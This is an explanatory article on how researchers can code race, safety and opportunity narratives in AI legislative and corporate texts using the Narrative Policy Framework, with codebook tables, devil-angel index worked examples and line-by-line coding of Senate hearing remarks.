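# Measuring how race, safety and opportunity narratives shape AI legislation and company safety commitments

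## What is being measured, and the theory behind it

Policy narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) are the stories that legislators, officials and companies tell when they argue over what to do about the technology. Three common ones are that a country or company must win a race, that the world must prevent a catastrophe, and that society must seize an opportunity. Researchers measure these narratives to find out whether they change what legislators and companies do or only justify it. For example, a senator who speaks of a race with China and then votes against a licensing rule may have been persuaded by the race narrative, or may have opposed the rule from the start and adopted the narrative later as a respectable reason.

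### The three stories and where they appear

In the race narrative, a rival will win at AI unless one's own side moves faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on national-security rhetoric in AI policy, gives an example. Announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

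In the safety narrative, advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm unless someone restrains or supervises its developers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

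In the opportunity narrative, AI will bring growth and public benefit unless rules or hesitation get in the way. Singapore has made AI adoption central to its economic and workforce strategy, and Chueri and Törnberg (2026) observe in *Meeting the Coming Wave* that parties around the world now repeat the narrative's language of investment and competitiveness.

Some warnings about AI fall outside the safety narrative. Chueri and Törnberg cite an October 2025 report from Senator Bernie Sanders, which warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. That warning concerns employment, and its natural remedies are labour laws. A researcher who classifies every threat as "safety" will greatly overcount how often legislators used the safety narrative.

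The stories appear in several kinds of text, including transcripts of hearings, where a legislative committee questions witnesses, usually in public, while it considers a bill or oversees an industry. The transcripts include both legislators' statements and witnesses' testimony, so the choice of witnesses affects what a researcher will find. In *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings*, Leach (2026) studied a series of hearings held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A count of stories in those transcripts therefore partly reflects whom the senators invited.

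Parliamentary speeches are less selective and far more numerous. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, covering 2023 to 2026. Even in 2026, less than one per cent of speeches were about AI and work.

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out priorities and goals for the technology, sometimes with a roadmap for reaching them. It is not a statute, and most of it is not binding until a legislature or ministry acts on it. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) read 22 strategies from the European Economic Area and observed three drafting committees over six months. They concluded that drafters use rhetoric deliberately, with both the wider public and other officials in mind. They also state that they cannot trace effects on behaviour from such texts.

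Companies write safety frameworks for their "frontier" models, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. In these frameworks, a developer states which severe risks it will test for (a standard example is help with building a biological weapon), which test results would count as dangerous, and which safeguards it would then apply. Developers revise these documents, so a researcher can compare successive versions and record whether a promise grew stronger or weaker.

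Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Alignment researchers supply many of the arguments behind the safety narrative, and some work at the companies that write safety frameworks.

### Cause or decoration

Several writers argue that narratives shape AI policy. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, calls them central drivers of AI law across borders and treats the choice of a narrative as a form of governance. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) traces the mismatch between American, Chinese and European policy to different national narratives, and blames that mismatch for weak international coordination. Both works rely on case studies, which can show that a narrative and a policy occurred together but have more trouble showing what the government would have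 done without the narrative.

Other accounts treat the stories more as tools. In the hearings that Leach studied, participants used narratives to argue for particular forms of governance and to portray the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further, arguing that officials and AI firms use national-security rhetoric strategically to make regulation look like a sacrifice of national strength. If that is right, speakers choose the story to suit a policy they already favour. The story could still affect policy by winning over undecided colleagues. But a correlation between race talk and light regulation would not prove that it had, because one commercial or partisan interest could produce both.

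### The Narrative Policy Framework

The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) is a theory and a set of methods for testing claims of this sort. It grew out of a dispute in policy studies between postpositivists, who hold that people understand policy through narratives and social constructions, and scholars who wanted theories with clear concepts, causal claims and predictions that could fail. The political scientist Paul Sabatier, a leading figure in the second group, asked that a theory be "clear enough to be wrong". In 1999 the first edition of *Theories of the Policy Process*, a standard collection, left out the postpositivists, and critics objected in a journal symposium the following year.

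The NPF's founders tried to satisfy both camps. *The Narrative Policy Framework*, by Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, holds that narratives construct social reality and that researchers can nonetheless measure them empirically. Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named the framework in 2010. In 2013, the textbook authors Kevin Smith and Christopher Larimer questioned whether postpositivist theory was compatible with what they called rational methods, but by 2015 they had changed their minds and commended the range of techniques in use.

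The framework divides a policy narrative into four elements. The setting is the context that the narrator treats as relevant, such as laws, geography, economic conditions or evidence. The characters are usually victims who suffer a harm, villains who cause it and heroes who promise to end it. The plot connects the characters to one another and to the setting over time. The moral is the point of the story, normally a policy solution.

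Cruz's remark about China contains all four elements. The setting is a contest between two countries, with European regulation in the background. China is the rival, and American developers are the heroes, though over-regulation could turn them into victims. The plot is a race whose outcome is still open, and the moral is that Congress should leave developers alone. Few sentences contain all four elements, so under the NPF a text needs only one character and some reference to a public policy to count as a policy narrative. Many researchers then add up the elements present to score a text's narrativity, or how much narrative it contains.

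Shanahan, Jones and colleagues list five assumptions beneath the method:

1. A reality exists apart from human perception, but the meanings that people give to it matter for policy.
2. Those meanings vary within limits, which beliefs, ideologies and norms set.
3. Narratives have general structural elements, such as characters and plots, that researchers can identify in any policy area.
4. Narratives operate at three levels at once: the individual, the group, and the institution or culture.
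5. Narrative plays a central role in how people process information, communicate and reason. The founders call this model of the person *homo narrans*, the storytelling human.

Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, acknowledge that researchers usually test hypotheses derived from such assumptions rather than the assumptions themselves. The *homo narrans* assumption matters most to anyone claiming that a story changed a vote. It rests on ten postulates, most of them from psychology. One is that people decide with limited time and information and so rely on shortcuts. Another is that an emotional reaction to a stimulus comes about 100 to 250 milliseconds before conscious thought.

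Findings like these make it plausible that a legislator notices a vivid story before a table of costs, though the legislator may not act differently as a result. Jones and colleagues report a survey experiment on COVID-19 in which stories of fear stood out more for respondents than stories of hope, but neither kind changed how likely they were to follow official health guidance. In another experiment they describe, on climate change, the narrator's identity mattered a good deal, as did whether the narrator shared the respondent's outlook. Both results bear on AI, because the safety narrative relies heavily on fear and the opportunity narrative on hope, and a senator may respond more to the laboratory chief who is testifying than to the story.

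Each of the three levels requires different evidence. The table lists the framework's levels and methods, and the kind of AI question each can address.

| Level | What the researcher studies | Suitable methods | Example of a question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | How a person takes in narratives and responds to them | Experiments, surveys, interviews, focus groups | Does reading a race story make a legislator keener to act on AI? |
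| Group | The narratives that parties, companies and coalitions use over time | Content analysis, network analysis, game theory, statistical models | Do politicians who tell the safety narrative sponsor stricter bills? |
| Institution or culture | The narratives that institutions and cultures carry | Process tracing, historical analysis, counterfactual analysis | Did an older national story about technology limit which AI laws a country considered? |

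Most NPF studies are at the group level and about American debates; few are at the institutional level. Applying a finding from one level to another requires further evidence. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment that sent varying emails about AI to about 7,300 US state legislators. Such an experiment can show how individual readers respond, but not why a legislature passed a particular act.

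### Frames are not narratives

Much of the research on AI politics measures frames, which are easy to mistake for stories. In the political scientist Robert Entman's widely used definition, to frame an issue is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A speaker can do that without characters or a plot, as in the statement "AI is a matter of national competitiveness".

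In *Bounded Stories*, Shanahan, Raile and colleagues (2018) found that NPF researchers had often confused frames with narratives, and proposed a narrower usage. In their account, a frame assigns an issue to a familiar category, and the narrative unfolds inside that category. The frame limits which morals make sense but does not determine which one a speaker draws. Their example is same-sex marriage framed as a moral issue. One speaker concludes that the law should forbid it because it violates a divine order, and another that the law should allow it because the golden rule demands equal treatment. Their 26 interviews with people who make decisions about floodplains in Montana supported this account, showing that a single frame could contain several narratives and that one person could hold several narratives at the same time.

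The same thing happens with AI. Two senators may both speak of competition with China, but one wants Congress to remove rules while the other wants it to fund public research and restrict exports of advanced chips. A simple count of frames puts both speeches in the same category because it omits the moral, which anyone who hopes to predict legislation from speeches needs.

Frames still carry some information about stories. *Stepping Forward* (Wolton, Crow and Heikkila, 2022) used automated coding on 5,708 state and local news articles about hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock, and found that characters and policy solutions differed significantly between frames. So a frame may be a rough clue to the narrative inside it, if someone has checked the connection for that issue.

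The largest AI studies have nevertheless measured only frames. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tracked three frames (innovation, ethics and competition) in about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter, 1,477 messages from Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Frames are a reasonable unit for studying who leads whose attention, which was Schiff's aim, but they are limited as a measure of stories. Schiff counted the innovation frame in 5,170 of the newspaper articles, competition in 3,957 and ethics in 3,921, an average of more than two frames per article. The presence of a frame in a long text is therefore weak evidence of which argument the writer was making.

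Researchers also have practical reasons to study frames. A program can often detect a frame from vocabulary or a single sentence. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025), whose cases include parliamentary speeches on AI, uses a language model to label sentences with the one or two frames that fit best. A story rarely fits into one sentence. The villain may go by different names in different paragraphs, and the moral may not come until the end, so a person or program has to read the whole speech and judge who plays which part.

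Chueri and Törnberg come closer to measuring narratives than most researchers do. They code a diagnosis (AI as a threat or an opportunity for work) separately from a response, which may be regulation, investment, training or compensation. The response resembles a narrative's moral, but it can be ambiguous without characters and a plot. For example, parties of every family call for training at similar rates, but some want it to speed AI adoption and others want it to protect workers from the effects.

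*Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its narrative frames must include at least one hero, villain or victim, as well as a conflict or resolution and a link to a wider cultural story. To keep the task manageable, coders name only the most central character for each role.

### How consistently researchers measure the elements

*A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework* (Kuenzler, Stauffer and colleagues, *Policy & Politics*, 2025) examined 189 NPF studies from 2005 to 2022. Characters appear consistently across these studies, but according to the summary on the journal's blog, plot and belief systems are underused or conceptually ambiguous. The review also found that empirical work still leans heavily towards the positivist side, although the framework's founders wanted to bridge the two camps.

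In the article's abstract, Kuenzler and colleagues sound more favourable. They report a "consistent focus on the core theoretical components" and take this as a sign that the framework is robust. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers can keep studying the same elements while measuring some of them poorly. Shanahan, Raile and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was practically no empirical NPF work on setting, one of the four core elements.

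Weak measurement of plot is a problem for research on AI, because the three narratives differ most in plot. An American AI laboratory can be the hero of both the race and opportunity narratives and the villain of the safety narrative. Recording the laboratory's role, the element that researchers have measured most reliably, separates the safety narrative from the other two but does not separate race from opportunity. To do that, a coder also has to identify whether the laboratory is beating a rival or curing a disease.

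### The objection that stories cannot be counted

Interpretive scholars, who study how people make meaning, object more fundamentally to counting narratives. They argue that a story's meaning depends on who tells it, to whom, where and when, so each telling is unique. If they are right, two "race narratives" in a dataset may have little in common except the coder's label. These scholars have their own traditions of narrative research. *Discourse, framing and narrative* compares narrative analysis with two other interpretive approaches and describes all three as now part of mainstream policy analysis.

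Hugh Miller, who has written on the narratives of cannabis legalisation, criticises content analysis. *Multiple Book Review Essay* (Smith-Walter, 2022) reports his view that counting words cannot establish what they mean and ignores the narrative around them. Worse, in his view, researchers may substitute their own understanding for the speaker's.

The NPF's founders call this the problem of narrative relativity and do not claim to have eliminated it. They argue that meanings vary, but not at random. Jones and colleagues point out that American liberals and conservatives who met the same neutrally worded account of COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020 would have read it differently, in ways predictable from their politics. Narrative strategies also recur across disputes. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues compare conflicts over windmills off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and at Judith Gap, Montana. The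 places and people have little in common, yet supporters in both are likely to stress that dependence on foreign energy harms all Americans, while opponents are likely to stress the few people whose view the turbines would spoil. Another recurring strategy, the devil-angel shift, concerns how far narrators vilify opponents or praise themselves.

Smith-Walter adds that in a competent content analysis, researchers read the texts first and then write codes that capture distinct meanings, rather than just counting words. For instance, the National Rifle Association calls supporters of gun control "gun grabbers", and a coder who knows the debate will record the hostility as well as the reference. Even Miller cites with approval an NPF study of an Oregon ballot measure that used both numbers and formal categories. Jones and Radaelli (2015), in *The narrative policy framework*, judged the framework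 and interpretivism "quite compatible", but conceded major differences over how researchers can know what a story means. All these defenders work within the NPF, and Jones and Radaelli's concession covers most of Miller's complaint.

The reply is convincing for texts whose context the coders know well. It is a much weaker justification for applying codes developed for one country or decade to another. For example, Schiff's ethics frame for 2017 to 2019 included safety alongside bias, transparency and human rights. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular later, as shown by the launch of the US AI Safety Institute and a series of international summits. A coder who applied the older category to a hearing from 2024 would put warnings about catastrophe in the same category as complaints about biased hiring software.

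Even perfect coding would not show whether a narrative caused a policy. Miller proposes that one sensible test of a narrative's power is whether governments adopt it. Smith-Walter thinks this test is reasonable in principle but can't settle the question, because too many other forces act on a policy at the same time to rule them all out. For example, a bill that its sponsors defended with a race narrative may have passed because of lobbying, an election or a deal on another issue.

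In *Narrative power in the narrative policy framework*, Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2025) accept policy decisions as an indirect measure of what a narrative achieved, but suggest comparing them with a counterfactual, which is some evidence of what would have happened without the narrative. In an experiment, researchers can get this evidence by withholding the narrative from a random share of readers. Outside the laboratory, they have to find bills or companies that were alike in most other respects but differed in the narratives people told about them.

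## Writing a coding scheme for the three stories

Before researchers can compare bills or companies by the stories people told about them, they have to record which stories the texts contain. A codebook sets the rules for that work. A good codebook lets two people working independently give the same speech the same labels. For the race, safety and opportunity stories, it has to define each plot, assign characters to roles, and keep the speaker's preferred policy separate from both.

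### The coding table

The table below adapts the NPF's elements to AI. The roles are typical but not required. A passage counts if it meets the NPF's minimum for a policy narrative and has the content that the inclusion rule requires. Speakers often leave out the "unless" half of a plot, and coders can accept it as implied.

| | Race | Safety | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A contest between countries or companies in which the lead could change hands | AI capabilities growing faster than anyone's control over them | A new industrial era, often likened to the early internet |
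| Hero | Domestic developers, or the government that backs them | Regulators, safety researchers, cautious developers | Entrepreneurs, and the workers and public services that adopt AI |
| Villain | The rival, sometimes joined by domestic regulators | Reckless developers, malicious users or the AI system itself | Regulators and pessimists |
| Victim | The nation, its allies and its values | Humanity, or a very large number of people | People who would go without the jobs, cures or growth |
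| Plot | The rival will win unless our side moves faster | AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone restrains or supervises its makers | AI will bring benefits unless something delays it |
| Moral | Code separately | Code separately | Code separately |
| Include if | The speaker presents a rival and treats relative speed as decisive | The speaker describes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm, caused by AI or its users | The speaker names a future benefit and something that could delay or prevent it |
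| Exclude if | The speaker praises national "leadership" without a rival, or discusses competition between firms as an antitrust matter | The harm would follow only from a rival's victory, or consists of bias, job losses or ordinary fraud | The speaker mentions benefits as a courtesy, with nothing standing in their way |

The exclusion rules are necessary because speakers borrow one another's vocabulary. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reports that Cruz used that word for the consequences of losing the race, after the Senate hearing of May 8, 2025. A keyword search would put his remark under safety, although the harm he describes comes from China winning. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* quotes him as saying that AI would become "a tool for global surveillance and control" under a Chinese victory. This is still a race story, since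 making American laboratories safer would not prevent that outcome.

The word "safe" can mislead a coder in the same way. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive described the company's founding belief that "safe and beneficial AI offers tremendous possibilities for humanity" (Altman, 2023). The sentence contains no policy proposal and mentions no threat to those possibilities, so it is neither a safety story nor an opportunity story.

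The opportunity story needs particular care because its obstacle is so often regulation. The obstacle could equally be a shortage of electricity, skilled workers or public trust. If coders accept only regulation as the obstacle, they will exclude versions of the story with other obstacles, and everyone they record as telling it will appear to dislike regulation.

### Why the moral needs its own code

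People who tell the same story often want different things from the government. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official transcript of the May hearing, begins with Cruz arguing that America has to beat China and should regulate AI as lightly as it once regulated the internet. He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out products with some rules suspended. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was "all for winning" too, and warned that if America moved slowly, it would face "another Huawei", the Chinese telecoms supplier whose equipment the United States later wanted to remove. But she favored federal research money, the CHIPS and Science Act (which pays for domestic chip-making) and bills on technical standards.

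People can use the race plot to argue either side of the same question. Cruz and Cantwell had jointly urged the Biden administration to drop a rule limiting exports of AI chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Cruz argued that the rule would have "handed over key markets to China". Other politicians cite the same rivalry as the reason to keep China from getting advanced chips. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri accepts that AI poses national security challenges but argues that they call for stronger safety rules.

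If a codebook defines the race story as an argument for deregulation, a study that uses it has assumed its conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 legislators vote on a licensing bill and 100 of them tell the race story. Of those 100, 60 want fewer rules, and 54 of these vote against the bill. The other 40 want public spending or export controls, and 10 of these vote against it. Among the 100 legislators who never mention a race, 60 vote against it. Opposition is therefore 64% among legislators who tell the race story and 60% among those who don't, a gap of 4 percentage points. Under the codebook's definition, only the 60 who want fewer rules count as telling the race story, and the measured gap grows to 40 points, with 90% opposed in that group and 50% among everyone else.

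If the researcher codes only the plot, 64 of the 100 people who tell the race story oppose the bill, compared with 60 of the 100 who don't, a gap of four percentage points. If the definition of "race" also requires a wish for fewer rules, 40 of the people who tell the race story move into the comparison group. Opposition is then 90 per cent among those still coded as "race" (54 of 60) and 50 per cent among everyone else (70 of 140). The gap grows to 40 points although no votes have changed, mostly because the new definition selects people who say they want fewer rules, and they tend to oppose the bill.

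A workable list of morals for AI policy might be:

- remove, delay or pre-empt rules;
- restrict exports or foreign access;
- spend public money on research, chips, energy or skills;
- impose binding safety rules;
- set voluntary standards or tests;
- seek an international agreement;
- some other policy;
- no policy.

Jones and colleagues also allow the moral to be a call to action, such as "Congress must wake up". Such a call belongs under "no policy", with a note, because we can't predict from it how anyone will vote on a particular bill.

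Coders should be able to record more than one moral. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Enables Americans to Make the Best and Most of Themselves*, Senator Ted Budd argues that a free market will keep the country ahead of Chinese developers. He then asks for the removal of "roadblocks", supports Cruz's sandbox bill and proposes that federal agencies lead in adopting AI tools. Only some of these proposals concern regulation.

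### Scope, cause and blame

NPF researchers code both the elements of a story and its narrative strategies, the ways a speaker arranges those elements to influence policy. Shanahan and colleagues list three strategies.

Scope of conflict is how many people the speaker tries to draw into the dispute. Speakers who present themselves as losing tend to widen it by saying that everyone bears the burden and only a few benefit. For example, a safety advocate might say that all of humanity bears the risk while a handful of companies collect the profits. Speakers who present themselves as winning tend to say that a few bear the burden and everyone benefits, which helps keep the dispute from widening. The coder notes who bears the burden and who benefits in the story, and whether each group is narrow or broad.

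The evidence linking narrative strategy to winning and losing is mixed. *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift* (Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty, 2022) studied 164 documents about American cities that limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. Neither side significantly changed its balance of heroes and villains after a new president's executive order gave one side a victory. The policy a group supported was a better guide to how it told the story than whether it was winning or losing. A coder should therefore identify the strategy from the text, not from who holds power.

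Causal mechanism concerns how the harm comes about, and so who deserves the blame. The NPF takes four types from the political scientist Deborah Stone. A cause is intentional if someone acts deliberately and wants the result, as when a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen. It is inadvertent if someone acts deliberately but does not want the harm, as when a laboratory trains a system that turns out to pursue a goal nobody chose. It is accidental if nobody directs the action or intends the result. It is mechanical if an intermediary, such as a machine or a bureaucracy, carries out someone else's design. AI is hard to fit into this last type because some speakers describe an AI system as a tool and others as an agent with aims. The codebook can follow the speaker's description and treat the system as a character, possibly the villain, if the speaker portrays it as wanting something.

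The mechanism is worth recording because the same one can make a story more persuasive on one issue and less persuasive on another. Smith-Walter and colleagues describe an experiment on restoring bison to public lands in which stories with intentional villains persuaded people more than mechanical ones. In another experiment, on campaign finance, the mechanical story won more support for public funding.

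### Computing the devil-angel index

The devil shift is a speaker's tendency to make opponents seem more wicked and more powerful than they are. In the angel shift, the speaker plays down villains and stresses how well their own side can solve the problem. NPF researchers usually combine the two in one index, where H is the number of heroes and V the number of villains:

(H − V) / (H + V)

The result runs from −1, when every such character is a villain, to +1, when every one is a hero.

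Suppose that a laboratory's chief executive tells a committee:

> My company tests every model before release, and the university teams who check our work make it even safer. But ordinary families will suffer because reckless start-ups skip the tests, foreign spies steal the results, and lobbyists fight every rule this committee writes.

The heroes are the company and the university teams, so H is 2. The villains are the start-ups, the spies and the lobbyists, so V is 3. The index is (2 − 3) / (2 + 3) = −0.2, a mild devil shift. The families are victims, so they don't affect the index.

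Published studies have used different formulas under the same name. Smith-Walter and colleagues trace part of the confusion to a typographical error in a 2013 article. A later team discovered the error by asking one of the article's authors. Some researchers count only the narrator as a hero and divide by the total number of characters, including victims. That formula gives the same speech a score of (1 − 3) / 6, or −0.33. Scores from two studies are directly comparable only if both used the same formula.

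The usual formula is undefined for a text without heroes or villains. It gives a single villain in one sentence a score of −1, the same as a long tirade against ten villains. It also ignores how powerful the villains appear, although power was half of the original idea. And it cannot show that a speaker exaggerated, because that requires an independent measure of how bad the opponents really are. Fullerton, Durnová and Weible (2025), in *Characterizing allies and opponents in gender policy debates*, study the shift through the beliefs and emotions that speakers attribute to allies and opponents, which may recover some of the lost detail.

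Victims matter a great deal in the safety story, and Smith-Walter and colleagues propose a measure for them called the "solidarity shift". It subtracts the count of heroes and villains from the count of victims, then divides by the total for all three. The executive's speech has a count of one for victims and five for heroes and villains combined, so it scores (1 − 5) / (1 + 5), or −0.67.

Their own results give reason for caution about relying on such an index. Documents in favour of sanctuary policies averaged 2.38 heroes, 2.56 villains and 4.63 victims, while documents against averaged 1.83, 5.14 and 2.44. Putting these averages into the formula gives about −0.03 for supporters and −0.48 for opponents. Yet the chapter reports mean scores of +0.506 and +0.609, and concludes that opponents relied more on victims. Averaging the scores of separate documents can give a different result from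 scoring the averages, but that can hardly explain why both signs changed and the order of the groups reversed. A calculation or reporting error seems more likely. A study of AI speeches should publish its counts of heroes, villains and victims beside any index, so that readers can make the same check.

### Three passages, line by line

The race passage is Cruz's remark announcing the May 2025 hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) contains all three sentences of the remark, including the familiar first one.

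The catastrophe warning is from the Senate's May 2023 hearing on AI oversight, where Senator John Kennedy offered three hypotheses. HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill* reprints them.

For opportunity, a suitable passage comes from Cruz's opening statement at the 2025 hearing, in the part that compares AI with the early internet.

| Line | Characters | Story | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz, announcement, 1: beat China by outracing it in innovation, without "European-style regulations" | Villain: China. Heroes: American innovators. Possible victims: developers whom regulation would burden | Race | Avoid new rules |
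| 2: new AI technologies will strengthen national security and create jobs and growth | Heroes: the technologies | Opportunity, with a link to race through security | None |
| 3: the hearing will find ways to "remove restraints" and bring about American dominance | Hero: the committee. Victim: the AI supply chain | Race | Remove rules |
| Kennedy, 1: many members of Congress do not understand AI | None yet; this is setting | None | None |
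| 2: Congress may regulate anyway, in a way that could "hurt this technology" | Villain: Congress, inadvertently. Victim: the technology | None, since the line names no benefit | Implied caution about rules |
| 3: a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone | Villain: the berserk wing. Victims: all of us | Safety | None |
| Cruz, opening statement, 1: in the 1990s Washington chose to regulate the internet lightly | Heroes: Congress and President Clinton | Opportunity | Light regulation |
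| 2: record gains in productivity and investment followed, with hundreds of thousands of new jobs | Beneficiaries: American workers and firms | Opportunity | None |
| 3: Europe chose heavy regulation and its economy fell behind | Villains: European regulators. Victims: European economies | Opportunity | Avoid Europe's rules |

A coder could have made several of these decisions differently. Kennedy says that the berserk wing might kill people "intentionally or unintentionally", which covers two of Stone's causes, so the scheme must let a coder enter both. A coder could also count the well-meaning but ignorant Congress as a second villain, but the devil-angel score here would be −1 either way, because the passage has no hero.

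Kennedy's warning about regulation is harder to code. It resembles Vice President Vance's claim in Paris in 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Vance described an industry that was just taking off, so a coder can reasonably see a benefit under threat, but Kennedy mentioned only the technology. The codebook should include both statements as worked examples because coders will see many like them.

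The passage also has the plot of the safety story but not its moral, since its only hint about policy is a worry that Congress will regulate badly. A researcher who assumed that every catastrophe warning was a call for regulation would have coded Kennedy as a supporter of regulation.

How coders classify the internet passage depends on the unit, meaning how much text receives one set of codes. By itself, the passage is an opportunity story that presents Europe as a warning rather than a feared rival. But Cruz's speech begins and ends with beating China. Coding each paragraph separately would record both the race and opportunity stories, while choosing only one story for the whole speech would leave out the opportunity story.

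### A hybrid, and two ways to count it

Some speakers fuse two stories into a single argument. An invented example, of a kind common in AI politics, runs as follows:

> Someone is going to build superhuman AI, and careless builders could get us all killed. Congress should help the developers who take that danger seriously to stay ahead.

The passage mentions a rival and treats speed as decisive, so it meets the inclusion rule for race. It also warns of mass death from AI, so it meets the rule for safety. Two defensible counting rules give different results. Under an "every story" rule, the coder records each story whose inclusion rule is met, so the passage counts as both race and safety. Under a "main reason" rule, the coder records only the story that supplies the reason for acting. The reason given for staying in front is to avoid the catastrophe, so the passage counts only as safety.

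The choice also affects ordinary passages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) argues for freedom over "heavy-handed regulation" in order to secure American leadership in the race. It adds that AI could benefit "consumers, workers, and families" as the internet did.

| Passage | "Every story" rule | "Main reason" rule |
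|---|---|---|
| Cruz, announcement | Race, opportunity | Race |
| Kennedy | Safety | Safety |
| Cruz on the internet | Opportunity | Opportunity |
| Chamber of Commerce | Race, opportunity | Race |
| Invented hybrid | Race, safety | Safety |
| **Totals** | **Race 3, safety 2, opportunity 3** | **Race 2, safety 2, opportunity 1** |

From the same five passages, one researcher could report that opportunity was as common as race and more common than safety, while another could report that it was the least common of the three. The "every story" rule suits a study of which arguments people use. The "main reason" rule is better for a study of what motivates a speaker, but it requires coders to judge motives from a few words, so they will probably disagree more. It is safest to record every story, mark the main one, and report both totals.

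Hybrids are also hard to code if the stories are treated as opposites. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, writes for the Internet Governance Project (2026) that many of the major players in AI governance want to believe in the danger and the race "at the same time". Mueller's main example is Anthropic, which by Mueller's account backed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, while also wanting to deny China advanced chips. Mueller calls the combination incoherent because pacing would require China's cooperation. A defender could answer that a lead gives the leader time for safety work and something to bargain with. The coder has to record both stories and both morals, but does not have to decide who is right.

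### What existing typologies miss

Researchers who would rather not write a codebook from scratch can borrow categories from earlier work. Three sets come close to the stories here.

Schiff defines the innovation frame by AI's economic promise and the competition frame by the threat of losing to China, and treats safety as part of the broad ethics frame. A text counts as using a frame if it contains at least one of that frame's keywords. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but like frame counts generally, it leaves out characters and morals. Schiff expects people who use the ethics frame to favour stricter regulation, and people who use the innovation frame to favour training and research funding. Both expectations are reasonable, but counting keywords cannot test them.

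*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the sociotechnical imaginaries of three groups, meaning their collective visions of a desirable future and of technology's part in reaching it. The groups are people who fear human extinction, accelerationists, and critical scholars who study AI's current harms. One manifesto-like text represents each group: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The paper compares each text's vision of the future, who wins and loses in it, the text's view of science, and how much choice it leaves to people.

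That last question would be a useful addition to a codebook, because a legislator who believes, as Cruz has said, that "AI is coming whether you like it or not" may see little point in a pause. But the scheme has no separate category for the race story. Accelerationists in this account want to unleash AI both for its benefits and for geopolitical advantage, so a senator who wants to cure cancer would get the same label as one who wants to beat China. Three manifestos also can't show how much the stories vary within each group, and politicians rarely use the language of manifestos.

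Mueller describes two main narratives, which conflict. In the danger narrative, AI might escape control and destroy humanity, and the policies that follow are a slowdown and global control. In the race narrative, the United States is competing with China in a race that will determine growth and national power, and the policies are acceleration, subsidies and measures to handicap China. Mueller adds and clearly prefers a third narrative, in which AI is one part of a global digital economy under ordinary market pressures.

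Mueller includes the policies in the definitions, and so has to treat much of 2026 as contradictory. An executive order of June 2 praised the country's refusal to burden AI companies with regulation, but also set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them at the end of the month. Mueller calls the order "schizophrenic". A coding scheme with separate columns for plot and moral would record it as a text with more than one moral, and a researcher could then measure how common such texts are.

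The table shows where each set of categories would put the stories.

| Typology | Race | Safety | Opportunity | Bias, jobs and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff | Competition | Ethics | Innovation | Mostly ethics |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Accelerationism | Existential risk | Accelerationism | Critical AI |
| Internet Governance Project | Race narrative | Danger narrative | Race narrative, in part | No clear place |

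Coders could instead record only whether a speaker wants to slow AI development or speed it up. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies this as one of three debates about AI, based on 57 interviews with AI professionals and a large body of news and social media. It makes a good extra code but cannot replace the stories, because the race and opportunity stories are both usually arguments for speed, and someone who wants to slow down may fear extinction or unemployment.

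### Whether bias, jobs and fraud need a fourth category

At the 2023 hearing where Kennedy spoke of a berserk wing, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of a clone of his own voice reading text that ChatGPT had written. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, the recording contained warnings about the exploitation of personal data, the spread of disinformation and "the deepening of societal inequalities". All three are dangers of AI, but none is a catastrophe as the coding table defines it.

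They could still reasonably go under safety, because legislators often propose the same remedies for both kinds of harm, such as audits and testing before release, and opponents attack both together. In his 2025 opening statement, Cruz objected to an executive order that "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and, soon afterwards, to tests for discrimination. One broad category might predict well enough in a study of whether warnings of any kind lead to audit rules. Fewer categories also give coders fewer chances to disagree.

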